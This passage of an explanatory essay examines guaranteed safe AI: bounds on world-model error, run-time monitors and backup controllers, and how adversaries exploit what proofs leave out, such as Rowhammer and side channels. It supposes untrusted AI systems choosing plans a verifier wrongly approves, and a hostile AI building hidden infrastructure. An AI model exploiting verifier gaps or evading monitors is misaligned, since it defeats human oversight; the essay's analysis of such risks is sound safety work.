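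Suppose she is 90% sure that the model of the drying room is never wrong, and has no idea what ε is if it is sometimes wrong. After N steps without an error, the probability of an error in the next N steps is at most 2.6%, whatever ε is. From the trials alone, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that the next N steps have at least a 5% chance of being error-free.

Almost all of this improvement comes from the engineer being 90% sure that the model of the room leaves out nothing important. An engineer who was only 50% sure would get a bound of 17%. A critic will raise the original objection again and ask how anyone could be 90% sure of that. The method does at least let two people who disagree about how sure to be see how much their disagreement changes the bound.

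### The states a new policy reaches

Even a well-supported ε may not apply to a new schedule. Suppose the old controller was cautious, so the drying room was above 48 °C in only one recorded step in 10,000. Suppose also that the model is always wrong above 48 °C and always right otherwise. Its average error over the records is then 0.0001. If an AI system proposes a faster schedule that spends half its time above 48 °C, the model's error rate on that schedule is one half, and the chance of ten correct steps in a row is about one in a thousand.

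*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result that bounds the difference between a policy's score in a model and its score in reality. In the proof, that difference is a sum of the model's one-step errors along the path the policy takes in reality. Errors in states the policy never visits contribute nothing, and a low average error along another policy's path does not ensure that the difference is small. Because the bound is already tight, the paper concludes that progress has to come from better ways of training models rather than better analysis.

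*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the bound that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model. Engineers can therefore run a proposed schedule in simulation, list the temperatures it reaches, and check the model at those temperatures before using the schedule to control the room. But the checks still require real measurements above 48 °C, where the timber might catch fire.

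Lobel and Parr avoid the problem by assuming that ε holds in every state and for every policy. A verifier needs that assumption to approve plans nobody has seen before, but the assumption is much stronger than a test record can support.

### How accurate current simulators are

Robotics provides some of the best evidence about realistic values of ε, because researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real machine. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five policies on a cheap robot arm and in a detailed simulation of it. None of the policies had been trained on real data from that set-up. Their ranking was the same in both settings, but the simulator overstated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

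These gaps imply a minimum value for ε. The arm acts 30 times a second and most tasks end after 30 seconds, so an attempt usually has at most 900 steps. ε must then be at least about 0.0001 to produce a 9-point difference in success rates, and at least about 0.0004 to produce a 31-point difference. These estimates are rough because researchers can do only a few runs on real robots. Even so, they are 100 to 400 times the error rate that a 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps allows.

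Some gaps are far larger. *CoRMA* (2026) includes results for FORGE, a method for assembly tasks in which the robot must feel its way into contact. In simulation, FORGE succeeded almost every time at meshing gears and inserting pegs, but on the real robot it succeeded 25.0% and 12.5% of the time, respectively. These percentages are uncertain because they come from only tens of real trials, but the drop is much too large to be chance.

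More favourable results mostly concern averages. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) simulated 200 random starting positions and found that simulation predicted real performance reliably when averaged over varied task instances. This helps in choosing between policies, but even 200 failure-free runs on a real robot would support only the claim that the failure rate is 1.5% or less.

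*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a way to use a simulator without assuming it is accurate. The researchers note that most studies test a policy in only 20 to 40 real trials, and that simulation alone can't support rigorous conclusions about the real world. They use the real trials to measure the simulator's error and correct a much larger set of simulated results. The resulting confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, and it is narrower than one from real trials alone if the simulator is good enough. But the interval is for average performance, and a few dozen real trials are very unlikely to contain an error that happens once in a million steps.

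These studies are not a fair test of guaranteed safe AI, because they used simulators designed to predict what a robot will do rather than to allow for everything it might do. A model with ranges, like the car brake model, could have a much smaller ε because it predicts less. Still, Hickok's simulator erred in the dangerous direction for all five policies. Hickok also cites a 2026 study, with 1,115 real runs, in which an established simulator, SIMPLER, ranked policies poorly in a different set-up from the one its developers had validated it on. So an ε measured in one laboratory may not hold in another.

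### Putting the errors inside the model

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, since it treats every model error as a disaster when most are not. For example, if the drying room warms by a degree when the model predicted it would cool, the controller reads the new temperature and keeps the heater off.

Robust decision processes use this by including the errors in the model. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The robust version replaces these with a set of possible probabilities, such as all those within some margin of the measured frequencies (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). An imaginary adversary, "Nature", then picks the member of the set that is worst for the policy. The policy's guaranteed score is what it achieves against that choice.

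The robust calculation can give a far lower bound than the simple formula. Suppose that at each step, whatever happened before, the chance of an unexpected one-degree rise is at most 0.0001, and that the room exceeds its limit only after three such rises in a row. Over 10,000 steps, the simple formula gives a risk of 63%, because at least one unexpected rise is likely. The robust calculation gives a risk of at most one in 100 million, because three rises in a row are so improbable.

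However, this result depends on knowing what kinds of error can happen. If the set also let Nature start a fire with probability 0.0001 at each step, the robust calculation would again give 63%. The engineer therefore has to justify claims about both the kinds of error and their frequency.

Computation is another limit. Grand-Clément shows that, for an arbitrary set of probabilities, even finding a given policy's worst-case score can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. If Nature can choose the probabilities in each state independently of those in other states, an algorithm can solve the problem efficiently by working through the states one at a time, which is called dynamic programming. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, dynamic programming works only if the probabilities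 are independent in this way, either between states or between state-action pairs.

Assuming that errors in different states are independent makes the guarantee weaker than it has to be. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls such uncertainty sets "quite conservative", because they can't express a connection between those errors. Suppose damp timber has a 1% risk of failure while the room is warming up and none afterwards, and dry timber has the same risk only afterwards. The timber is either damp or dry throughout, so the true risk is 1% in both cases. If the errors are treated as independent, the worst case has the timber damp during the warm-up and dry afterwards, and the calculated risk is almost 2%. In a model with thousands of states, such overestimates could lead the verifier to reject good policies. The 2018 paper reduces the problem by letting all the probabilities depend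 on a few shared factors.

The robust approach also depends on whether the model is right. In an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes, students must prove that a robust policy achieves its guaranteed score with a probability at least as high as the probability that the set contains the true dynamics. If engineers can justify only 95% confidence in the set, they can justify only 95% confidence in the guarantee, even if a calculation that assumes the set is correct gives a risk of one in 100 million.

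### Short deployments and re-verification

Dickson predicted that guarantees about the physical world would hold at best for short periods. The formula partly supports this, because for any fixed ε above zero, (1 − ε)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) explains that tiny errors can matter so much in the long run because one of two almost identical systems may be able to reach a state that the other never can. So if the model has even a tiny chance of a dangerous error at every step, the proof that the drying room stays within its limit forever gives no assurance that the real room will.

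Proponents respond with a plan to run an AI system for a fixed period and verify it again before the next. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges a trade-off, since a policy is easier to verify for a shorter period but the next verification has to be ready sooner.

Shorter periods do not by themselves reduce the total risk. If 10,000 steps are split into ten deployments of 1,000, with ε still at 0.0001, each deployment has a guarantee of about 90%. But the probability that all ten go well is 0.905^10, or about 37%, the same as for a single deployment of 10,000 steps. Someone who saw only the ten separate certificates could easily miss this. A regulator who cares about the risk per year should therefore set a limit for the year and divide it among the deployments.

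Re-verification helps if the model's errors come from out-of-date information. Suppose the chance of an error is one in a million at the first step after the engineers measure the room, two in a million at the second, and so on. If they measure only at the start, the bound on the risk over 1,000 steps is 39%. If they measure again every ten steps and verify the next ten from the new reading, it falls to about 0.55%. Frequent measurement can therefore keep the risk manageable even when errors grow over time, but it doesn't help with something the model always omits, such as an open door that no sensor detects.

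A short deployment also gives people a chance to stop. If a backup controller can take over safely, the model only has to be accurate until the handover is complete. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only two steps ahead.

The remaining benefit comes from evidence, since each error-free deployment is a reason to believe that ε is lower than the engineers could previously show. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation improves the conservative predictions. If the engineer who was 90% sure of her model observes N error-free steps, the risk of an error in the next N/10 steps is at most 0.4%. If those steps are also error-free, she can allow a longer deployment for a similar risk.

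In her case the total risk also stops accumulating. If the model is never wrong, more deployments won't produce an error, so the probability that one ever happens can't exceed her original 10% doubt. Dickson's prediction is therefore too pessimistic when the main uncertainty is about a permanent fact, such as whether the room has a window, but it is right when each step brings a new chance of error, however good the record so far.

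A good record is also evidence only about the system that produced it. The same 2026 paper mentions methods for carrying evidence over when an autonomous car's software changes, but some of them assume that the change was an improvement. If an AI system proposed a new policy every day, anyone using those methods would have to justify that assumption for each one.

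## Detecting model failure during use

A new policy has no track record, so errors in the world model's predictions about it may come to light only once it is running. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a run-time monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions, and a backup controller, which takes over when the two don't match. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the idea to Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, where a monitor could detect when real bounces differ from the simulated ones and switch to a backup.

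If the system keeps some distance from danger, a monitor can make many disagreements between model and world harmless.

### A margin for surprises

In the timber-drying room, where the modelled heater adds at most 4 degrees a minute, heating at 46 °C may take the temperature to the 50 °C limit, which leaves no allowance for a mistake in the model. The engineers could instead verify the ordinary controller to 49 °C, so that it heats only at or below 45 °C. If the temperature then rises in one step by up to 1 degree more than the model allows, the room reaches at most 45 + 4 + 1 = 50 °C. The monitor trips, and the backup takes over before the room gets too hot.

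This requires lowering the heating threshold by one degree, but the engineers then only have to assume that the model is wrong by at most one degree in the step before the monitor trips, rather than that it is right. A 2-degree error still breaks the limit, because the room reaches 51 °C before anything can respond.

The backup also has its own model. If it only switches the heater off, the room still warms by half a degree a minute while the boiler-room door is open. A room at 49 °C then rises to 49.5 °C, above the model's maximum of 48.5 °C, and the monitor trips in time. But the room still reaches 50 °C a minute later and 50.5 °C a minute after that. A backup that also runs a fan would work if the fan removes at least one further degree a minute, which the engineers have to establish separately with the door open.

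The formula (1 − ε)^n treats every model error as a failure, so it allowed a 63% risk with ε at 0.0001 over 10,000 steps. If at most one model error in 100 exceeds the margin or defeats the backup, whatever has happened before, the risk is at most 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1%. But the engineers need evidence for the one-in-100 figure, and it has to cover events that both cause a model error and disable the fan, such as an electrical fault.

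### Keeping the system recoverable

The ordinary controller in this example follows a simple rule that engineers can verify, whereas an advanced AI system has no such rule. Control engineers have long used the simplex architecture for unverified controllers. In this design, a decision module switches to a trusted backup when the advanced controller might soon cause a safety violation. It is difficult to build a backup that engineers can prove safe in advance.

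Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. (CPS, or cyber-physical systems, are machines controlled by software.) Their design treats both controllers as black boxes and repeats the following cycle.

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that starts with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety.
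3. The decision module uses the model to check whether the plan keeps the system safe at every step and forever afterwards, under every disturbance the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

Suppose the drying room is at 44 °C and a neural network proposes heating. The backup's plan is to heat for one minute and then leave the heater off. According to the model, the room reaches 48 °C at most and then cools, so the plan passes the 49 °C check. If the room starts at 46 °C, the same plan might take it to 50 °C, so the module rejects the plan and keeps the heater off.

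The module only has to check that the next command is *recoverable*, which Mehmood and colleagues define as leaving a safe way out. It does not have to predict what the neural network will command in an hour's time. The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow.

Ammann suggests that the architecture reduces the need for a holistic definition of safety, since the advanced controller only has to stay recoverable. This seems partly right, because the engineers don't have to define good behaviour for the neural network. But a safe plan is one that avoids forbidden states, so somebody still has to specify those states.

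A module could be safe simply by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a second theorem. It shows that the advanced controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

In a simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side, and the decision module rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All the robots arrived, and they stayed at least 1.724 units apart, against a required 1.7. In another simulation, groups of F-16 fighter aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, with neural networks for collision avoidance as the backup. When three aircraft used those networks directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, against a required 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the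 smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

These results show that an arrangement can be safer than either of its controllers, but they don't show what happens when the model is wrong, because the same F-16 model both moved the simulated aircraft and supplied the predictions. In the last test, a model error of more than half a foot could have broken the 1,500-foot requirement, though a near mid-air collision is usually defined as one within 500 feet, which leaves a margin much like the extra degree in the drying room. Mehmood and colleagues say that their checks assume an accurate model. For the robots, they also calculated how far small disturbances at every step could spread, which took about 2 milliseconds, but this requires knowing how large the disturbances can be.

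### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Black-box simplex checks commands against the model, so a separate method is needed to check the model against the world. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) provides one. It accepts the critics' premise that every possible model deviates from the real world, and says that where the system doesn't fit the model, "all bets are off". The method takes a model that engineers have already proved safe and derives from it the exact conditions to check during use.

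Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. An engineer might simply monitor the water level, but that alarm would come after the overflow. ModelPlex starts instead from the statement that the model can get from the previous readings to the current ones. A theorem prover simplifies this statement, drops whatever is always true, and leaves a few pieces of arithmetic for the monitor to check with real numbers. For the tank they are

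−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T

x⁺ = x + f × t

0 ≤ t ≤ T, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

Here x is the previous water level, x⁺ the current one, m the maximum, f the flow into the tank, t the time since the last reading and T the longest time allowed between readings. The first line is true if the controller chose a flow that cannot overfill the tank before the next reading. The second is true if the water rose by the amount that flow would produce.

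Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of consecutive readings passes, the tank is safe at every reading. Each passed check means that the model allows the step that just happened. If every check passes, the model allows the whole history, and the original proof covers every history the model allows. This holds whatever caused the readings. For example, if the boiler-room door is open but the drying room still warms and cools within the modelled ranges, the proof still applies.

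This theorem connects the proof to the real machine only up to the latest reading, so the tank may already be overflowing when a check fails. ModelPlex therefore has three kinds of monitor. A *model monitor* makes the comparison just described. A *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect. A *prediction monitor* checks whether the next state could be unsafe if the real system deviated from the model by up to a stated amount, and triggers the backup if so. The stated amount corresponds to the one degree in the drying room example. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

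The researchers demonstrated two of the monitors on a simulated tank with a maximum level of 1. After 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor had the tank drained instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, they added an inflow that the model didn't include. The model monitor detected it at the next reading, and the backup kept the tank safe because the extra water was only a tenth of the maximum level. The controller monitor alone would have missed it, since every command was correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) names this ability to detect model errors as an advantage over simplex monitors, which check the safety of the control decisions but not the rest of the model.

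ModelPlex also produced controller monitors for cruise control, speed limits, a European train control system and a ground robot. For four of the five systems, including the tank, the newer version of the software generated the controller monitor automatically in less than 24 seconds. But ModelPlex produced model monitors for only three systems and a prediction monitor only for the tank. The model monitor for speed limits contained 19,850 arithmetic and logical operations, compared with 163 for the controller monitor from the newer software. So in 2016 the method was less mature for checking whether the world still fits the model, which is the critics' concern, than for checking the controller.

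### A backup controller in the air

The neural networks in the F-16 study came from a version of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed. ACAS X is itself a kind of backup that tells a pilot to climb, descend or hold back when pilots and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Its verification therefore shows how much a proof can establish about a real backup whose model includes a person.

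The system chooses its advice from a very large table of scores, interpolating between entries. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, considered a direct proof about this table intractable, so they proved a theorem about the advice. For each instruction, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it will always prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A theorem prover checked the result.

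The theorem assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed, and that the horizontal speed between the two aircraft is constant. The pilot has to respond within a set delay, typically five seconds for a first instruction, and then accelerate at a set rate or more, typically a quarter of gravity. Within those limits the pilot may do anything, so this is a nondeterministic model of human behaviour of the kind the position paper proposes. The model works because the pilot has one narrow task, and it does not cover a pilot who ignores the instruction.

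Jeannin and colleagues then compared the theorem with the table of a development version, checking 648 billion entries in about eight days on a computer cluster. The strictest condition requires the first instruction to be safe even if the system never corrects it. About 15 billion entries failed this condition although a safe alternative existed. Most of these failures were less serious than the count suggests, because ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. When the researchers allowed for a later correction, between 32 million and 899 million entries failed, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, or at most 0.14% of the table. Some of those may also be safe, because the proved conditions are cautious.

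In at least one failure, the system gave plainly bad advice. It told a climbing pilot not to climb, and unless a later instruction corrected this, obeying would have led to a near collision that the original course would have avoided. The developers had already found this behaviour through simulation and were fixing it, so the case shows that the proof can be used to find real faults, but not that testing would have missed them. The researchers gave the developers other failures to use in stress tests.

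The proof left much to testing. It did not cover sensor errors or the interpolated scores between table entries, and the check treated the positions and speeds of both aircraft as exactly known. Other teams simulated many encounters, some from recorded flights. These simulations captured more detail but could cover only a finite number of cases.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxed the least realistic assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may turn, climb or descend, even in the worst possible way. It proved that from suitable starting positions the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This requires a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because nobody can guarantee an escape from an aircraft that is strictly more agile. Researchers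 are still building on the original theorem about safe positions, which doesn't depend on any particular version of the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses it to show how a safety proof can carry over when engineers rewrite part of a model.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Jeannin and colleagues explain that ACAS X has to avoid collisions without interrupting pilots too often, and that no design can fully achieve both when nobody knows how the pilot will behave. Any monitor faces a similar trade-off. Measurements from a real tank would almost never satisfy x⁺ = x + f × t exactly, because sensors are noisy. Mitsch and Platzer warn that a monitor for such an exact model would trigger the backup rather often, and they recommend including the expected noise in the model.

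A monitor that allows for measurement noise takes longer to detect a model failure. Suppose the drying room's thermometer may be off by half a degree either way, so the measured change between two readings may be off by up to a degree. To rule out false alarms, the monitor has to ignore any gap of up to one degree between the readings and the model. If the boiler-room door opens when the room is at 49 °C, the true gap grows by one degree a minute. After two minutes it is two degrees, but the measured gap may be only one. The monitor is certain to trip only after three minutes, when the room has reached 50.5 °C.

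The engineers can buy a better thermometer, keep the room cooler or accept some false alarms. If a more sensitive monitor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 steps and the controller acts every minute, there will be about 526 false alarms a year. In the drying room, each one interrupts heating briefly. In a system with an expensive backup, operators would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

It is harder to know how often a monitor will miss something if it is a learned system. A commenter in the forum discussion *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?* expects such detectors to combine neural networks with other resources, such as scientific literature and program code. No theorem like ModelPlex's would cover such a detector, so developers would have to estimate its detection rate from tests. If it caught 95% of dangerous deviations, it could reduce the risk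 twentyfold, but testers could confirm that rate only for the kinds of deviation they had thought to include.

### When monitoring restores a guarantee

In the drying room, the guarantee is that the ordinary controller, monitor and backup together keep the temperature within the limit, provided that the model is wrong by at most one degree before the monitor trips and that the fan cools the room as described. This claim would be false without the monitor, which gives a fuller answer to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that monitoring is pointless for anyone with a guarantee.

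The reply is sound, but the original objection now applies to the one degree and the fan, which is often progress. For example, a heater has a maximum power, so an engineer may be able to show that no heater fault can raise the temperature by more than five degrees a minute, even if she can't predict how much the heater will raise it on a given day. Whether a similar limit exists for other systems depends on three conditions.

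A monitor can detect a model failure only if the failure is observable. A ModelPlex monitor compares only the quantities in the model, and only when the sensors take readings. If the timber starts to smoulder without warming the air near the thermometer, every check will pass. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors can only partly measure. This helps with quantities that engineers know they can't measure exactly, but not with quantities missing from the model.

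The monitor also has to detect the failure in time. More frequent readings help when errors build up gradually, as with the open door, but not when a single action, such as publishing a secret, does the damage, because the first observation that contradicts the model then comes after the harm.

Finally, the system must be able to reach a safe state. An autonomous car can pull over and stop, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that aircraft that can't stop could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. But even a good backup can come too late. In 11 to 14 billion of the table entries that Jeannin and colleagues checked, no available instruction met their conditions, even with a later correction. The commenter on catastrophe detectors makes the more general point that there might be no safe fallback action. This matters for electrical grids, which Ammann considers a good use of guaranteed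 safe AI, because hospitals and water pumps depend on them and switching a grid off can itself be a disaster.

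## Adversaries and the layers a model leaves out

A margin of one degree protects the timber-drying room against chance surprises, but it may not protect against somebody who has read the safety proof and wants a fire. Such attackers, and AI systems that act like them, are a main reason proponents of guaranteed safe AI want proofs. In the discussion below Dickson's essay, Omohundro wrote that testing is a good first pass and gives real bounds on the failure rate if people use a system the way they tested it. An attacker instead looks for unusual inputs, such as a character that breaks the program or a message too long for the memory set aside for it.

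Suppose a dishonest engineer builds an electronic lock that also opens for one secret 64-bit code. A billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding that code, and the engineer needs only one try. A proof has to cover all 2^64 codes, so an attempt to prove that the lock opens only for its owner would fail.

But if the lock has a valid proof, a capable attacker will stop trying codes and look for whatever the proof left out.

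### Why a small average error gives no protection

Suppose the drying room can follow 10,000 different schedules, and the world model is wrong about one of them. A schedule picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being that one, but an attacker who knows which one it is can pick it every time.

There is a simple formula for the cases in between. Let ε be the model's error rate over the schedules that the engineers test. If no schedule is more than C times as likely to come from the AI system as from the tests, then

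probability that the model is wrong about the AI's schedule ≤ C × ε

If the engineers test all schedules equally and the AI system also picks at random, C is 1. If it always picks the same schedule, C is 10,000 and the bound is 100%, which rules out nothing. The engineers could limit how selective the AI system may be, but it is useful because it is selective. Otherwise they have to show that the model isn't dangerously wrong about any schedule.

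Suppose the model correctly predicts that 9,999 heating schedules take at least ten hours, but wrongly predicts eight hours for the last one because it omits the smouldering that such rapid heating causes. An AI system told to find the fastest schedule that passes verification will choose that one every time, even without malice.

Image classifiers have the same weakness. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how designers use gradient-based optimisation (repeated small changes in whichever direction helps most) to find a neural network that makes few errors. An attacker can then use the same method to find images that cause the network to make large errors.

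Guaranteed safe AI is supposed to work with proposals from an AI system that nobody trusts, so it can't assume that the system isn't searching for flaws. Some powerful systems may not be adversaries, and so may rarely land on flaws. But a sound over-approximation still holds when a system does search for them, unlike a per-step error rate measured under ordinary use.

### A bridge that follows the rules and falls down

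Omohundro answered Dickson's prediction of rough, short-lived guarantees with the example of bridges. The world has about five million of them, many have lasted for hundreds of years, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers achieve this with design rules, equations and tables of material properties, and they know when these apply.

An AI system that designs bridges could follow the same rules. If somebody wrote the rules and a design in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, "this design follows the rules" would become a theorem with a proof certificate.

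Another participant replied that this misunderstands what such a proof would achieve. The rules usually work for people who want a good bridge, but someone who wanted a collapse could look for a design that follows the rules and would still fall down. The critic didn't expect such a design to be difficult to find, and also doubted that anyone has stated the rules precisely enough to prove compliance with them.

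The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State illustrates the critic's case. It collapsed in a moderate wind in November 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, as was normal at the time, and had missed that wind can amplify the twisting of a flexible deck. A certificate that the bridge followed 1930s practice could have been valid, and a saboteur who understood the effect could have chosen that deck on purpose.

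The good record of bridges also comes from the work of honest engineers. It supports a low ε in the formula above for designs like theirs, but a hostile designer may have a very large C.

Omohundro conceded much of this, agreeing that today's engineering practices are unlikely to be robust against powerful adversaries. He said the bridge example was meant only to answer Dickson's remark about rough approximations and short periods. He still valued the certificate because nobody would have to rely on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt.

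He made a more ambitious proposal for handling adversaries, which was to specify a class of them and prove that the system withstands everything they can do. A technique called branch and bound makes this possible without trying each action separately. The program divides the possible actions into groups and calculates an upper limit on the harm from each group. It discards the groups that are certainly safe and splits the rest into smaller ones.

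This is a better answer than the certificate, and it would catch the saboteur if the model included the effect of wind on a flexible deck. Otherwise, the program would discard the fatal design as safe.

### Keeping to a specification and harming nothing else

Another commenter, who strongly supports programs that come with proofs, pointed out that "this program is secure" and "this program is harmless" are very different claims. A C program can come with a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. A proof of its complete behaviour is harder, but the commenter considered it a realistic extension of current techniques.

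Suppose the program has internet access, and an old database server somewhere has an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests would trigger. To prove that the program will never send such a series, the verifier would need a model of every system the program might contact, including any unknown bugs. A program that affects nothing would be easy to prove safe, but useless.

The first task concerns one known program and all its possible inputs, while the second concerns all the systems that its outputs might reach, which nobody has listed. Even the original work on proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the receiving computer checks, did not aim to show that a system does exactly what its specification requires.

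Omohundro focuses on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI systems, which turns much of the second task into many cases of the first. The owner would prove that the database meets its specification whatever requests arrive, so nobody would have to predict what an AI system might send.

This seems to be the most promising version of the programme, but somebody has to do the work for every system worth attacking. Omohundro expects society to replace its insecure power-grid controllers and telephone systems only after some big event forces it to, and he accepted that the transition might involve great hardship and loss of life. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

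### Memory that changes without a write

Even the easier task needs a model of the computer that runs the program. In the usual digital model, memory is a list of numbered cells, and a cell changes only when something writes to it.

A real memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors leak, so the chip refreshes them many times a second. The capacitors sit in rows, and every access to one row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program accesses the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to access. Attackers can use it to extract cryptographic keys or take control of a computer.

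Ordinary programs rarely access memory in this way, so the digital model's average error is tiny, but a Rowhammer program is written to cause that error, millions of times if necessary.

Manufacturers responded by adding circuits that refresh the neighbours of frequently accessed rows, but attackers found access patterns that these circuits miss. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google presented an attack called Phoenix. It worked on all 15 DDR5 memory modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix, and could give an attacker full control of an ordinary PC in under two minutes. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the computer by about 8%.

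Graphics processors, which run most large AI models, are also vulnerable. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia card. A single flip reduced the accuracy of an image classifier from 80% to 0.1%. A proof about the original classifier would have remained valid, but the card was no longer running that classifier. Nvidia recommended switching on error correction, which can slow AI workloads on that card by up to 10%.

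Processor side channels usually break secrecy rather than memory protection. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, and in the digital model it is as if those instructions had never run. But they may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and another program can work out which data by timing its own accesses. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which became public in January 2018, used this to read secrets across boundaries that are secure in the digital model.

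The protections against these attacks have themselves needed fixes. In May 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed how to bypass Intel's protection against one form of Spectre, and Intel issued an update for the affected processors.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. It is probably the best-known example of verified systems software. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its C code does what its specification requires, and they later added proofs about security.

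The developers also publish the assumptions behind the proofs. They assume that the hardware works as specified, stays within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. They also assume that certain assembly code is correct and that the kernel starts up and manages the processor's caches correctly. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trusted or kept under control. The security proofs do not rule out leaks through timing.

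Rowhammer violates the first of these assumptions, and side channels exploit the last exclusion. Meltdown also affected seL4 on Intel processors, and the developers added an option that keeps most of the kernel's data out of reach while other programs run. None of this revealed a mistake in the proof. These cases illustrate well the proponents' claim that formal methods make assumptions explicit, because a reader could see from the list where to look for trouble, though an attacker can read it too.

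Hatfield-Dodds also asks proponents to show that the verification itself is sound. The compression library lean-zip shows how easily some assumptions can be overlooked. Its developers proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. But the code that reads ZIP archive headers had no proofs, and it reserved memory according to a size given in the file without checking it. The Lean runtime, the code that verified Lean programs rely on when they run, had a more basic error that let it write past the end of the memory it had reserved.

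An older study of compilers (programs that translate code for the machine) found much the same pattern in CompCert, which is only partly verified. The study found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. This is encouraging about proofs, but an attacker can concentrate on the parts of a system that have not been proved.

### Modelling each layer on the one below

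It isn't obvious how much physical detail a model should include. In the discussion below Dickson's essay, a commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the container ship *Dali* would keep its power. The ship lost power in March 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The proof is trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but impossible at the level of basic physics.

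Omohundro replied that engineers can't prevent every physical failure, but they can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage, for example with an anchor that drops automatically when a ship's systems fail. For the wider problem, he proposes designing systems to be verifiable and justifying each layer of a model by the layer below. A chip's digital behaviour would follow from its physical layout, the layout's behaviour from electrodynamics and material properties, and so on down to fundamental physics.

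At each boundary, the upper model has to be a sound over-approximation of the lower one. If this holds throughout, a proof about the program carries down to the lowest layer.

Omohundro considers Rowhammer a problem that only AI and formal methods can solve. He proposes modeling the electrical effect behind it, describing every pattern of memory access that flips a bit, and having AI systems rewrite programs with a proof that the new programs never produce those patterns.

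Suppose, as a simplification, that a bit in memory can flip only after a program has accessed the neighbouring rows H times since the last refresh. If the memory counts these accesses and refreshes the threatened row before the count reaches H, no bit flips and the digital model is correct. This is practical, since a 2024 update to the DDR5 standard includes this kind of counting.

The proof is short, but H comes from measurement. In tests published in 2014, the lowest number of accesses that flipped a bit was 139,000. By 2020, researchers had found newer chips in which about 4,800 were enough. A guarantee with H set at 100,000 would have held for the first chips and failed for the later ones, even if the digital design had stayed the same. Attackers have also flipped bits two rows away, partly by using the refreshes meant to protect the row in between. A model that included only immediate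 neighbours would not have covered this attack.

Layered modelling lets engineers measure previously unexplained failures and keep a list of effects that they can extend. They still have to discover each effect, often after attackers have.

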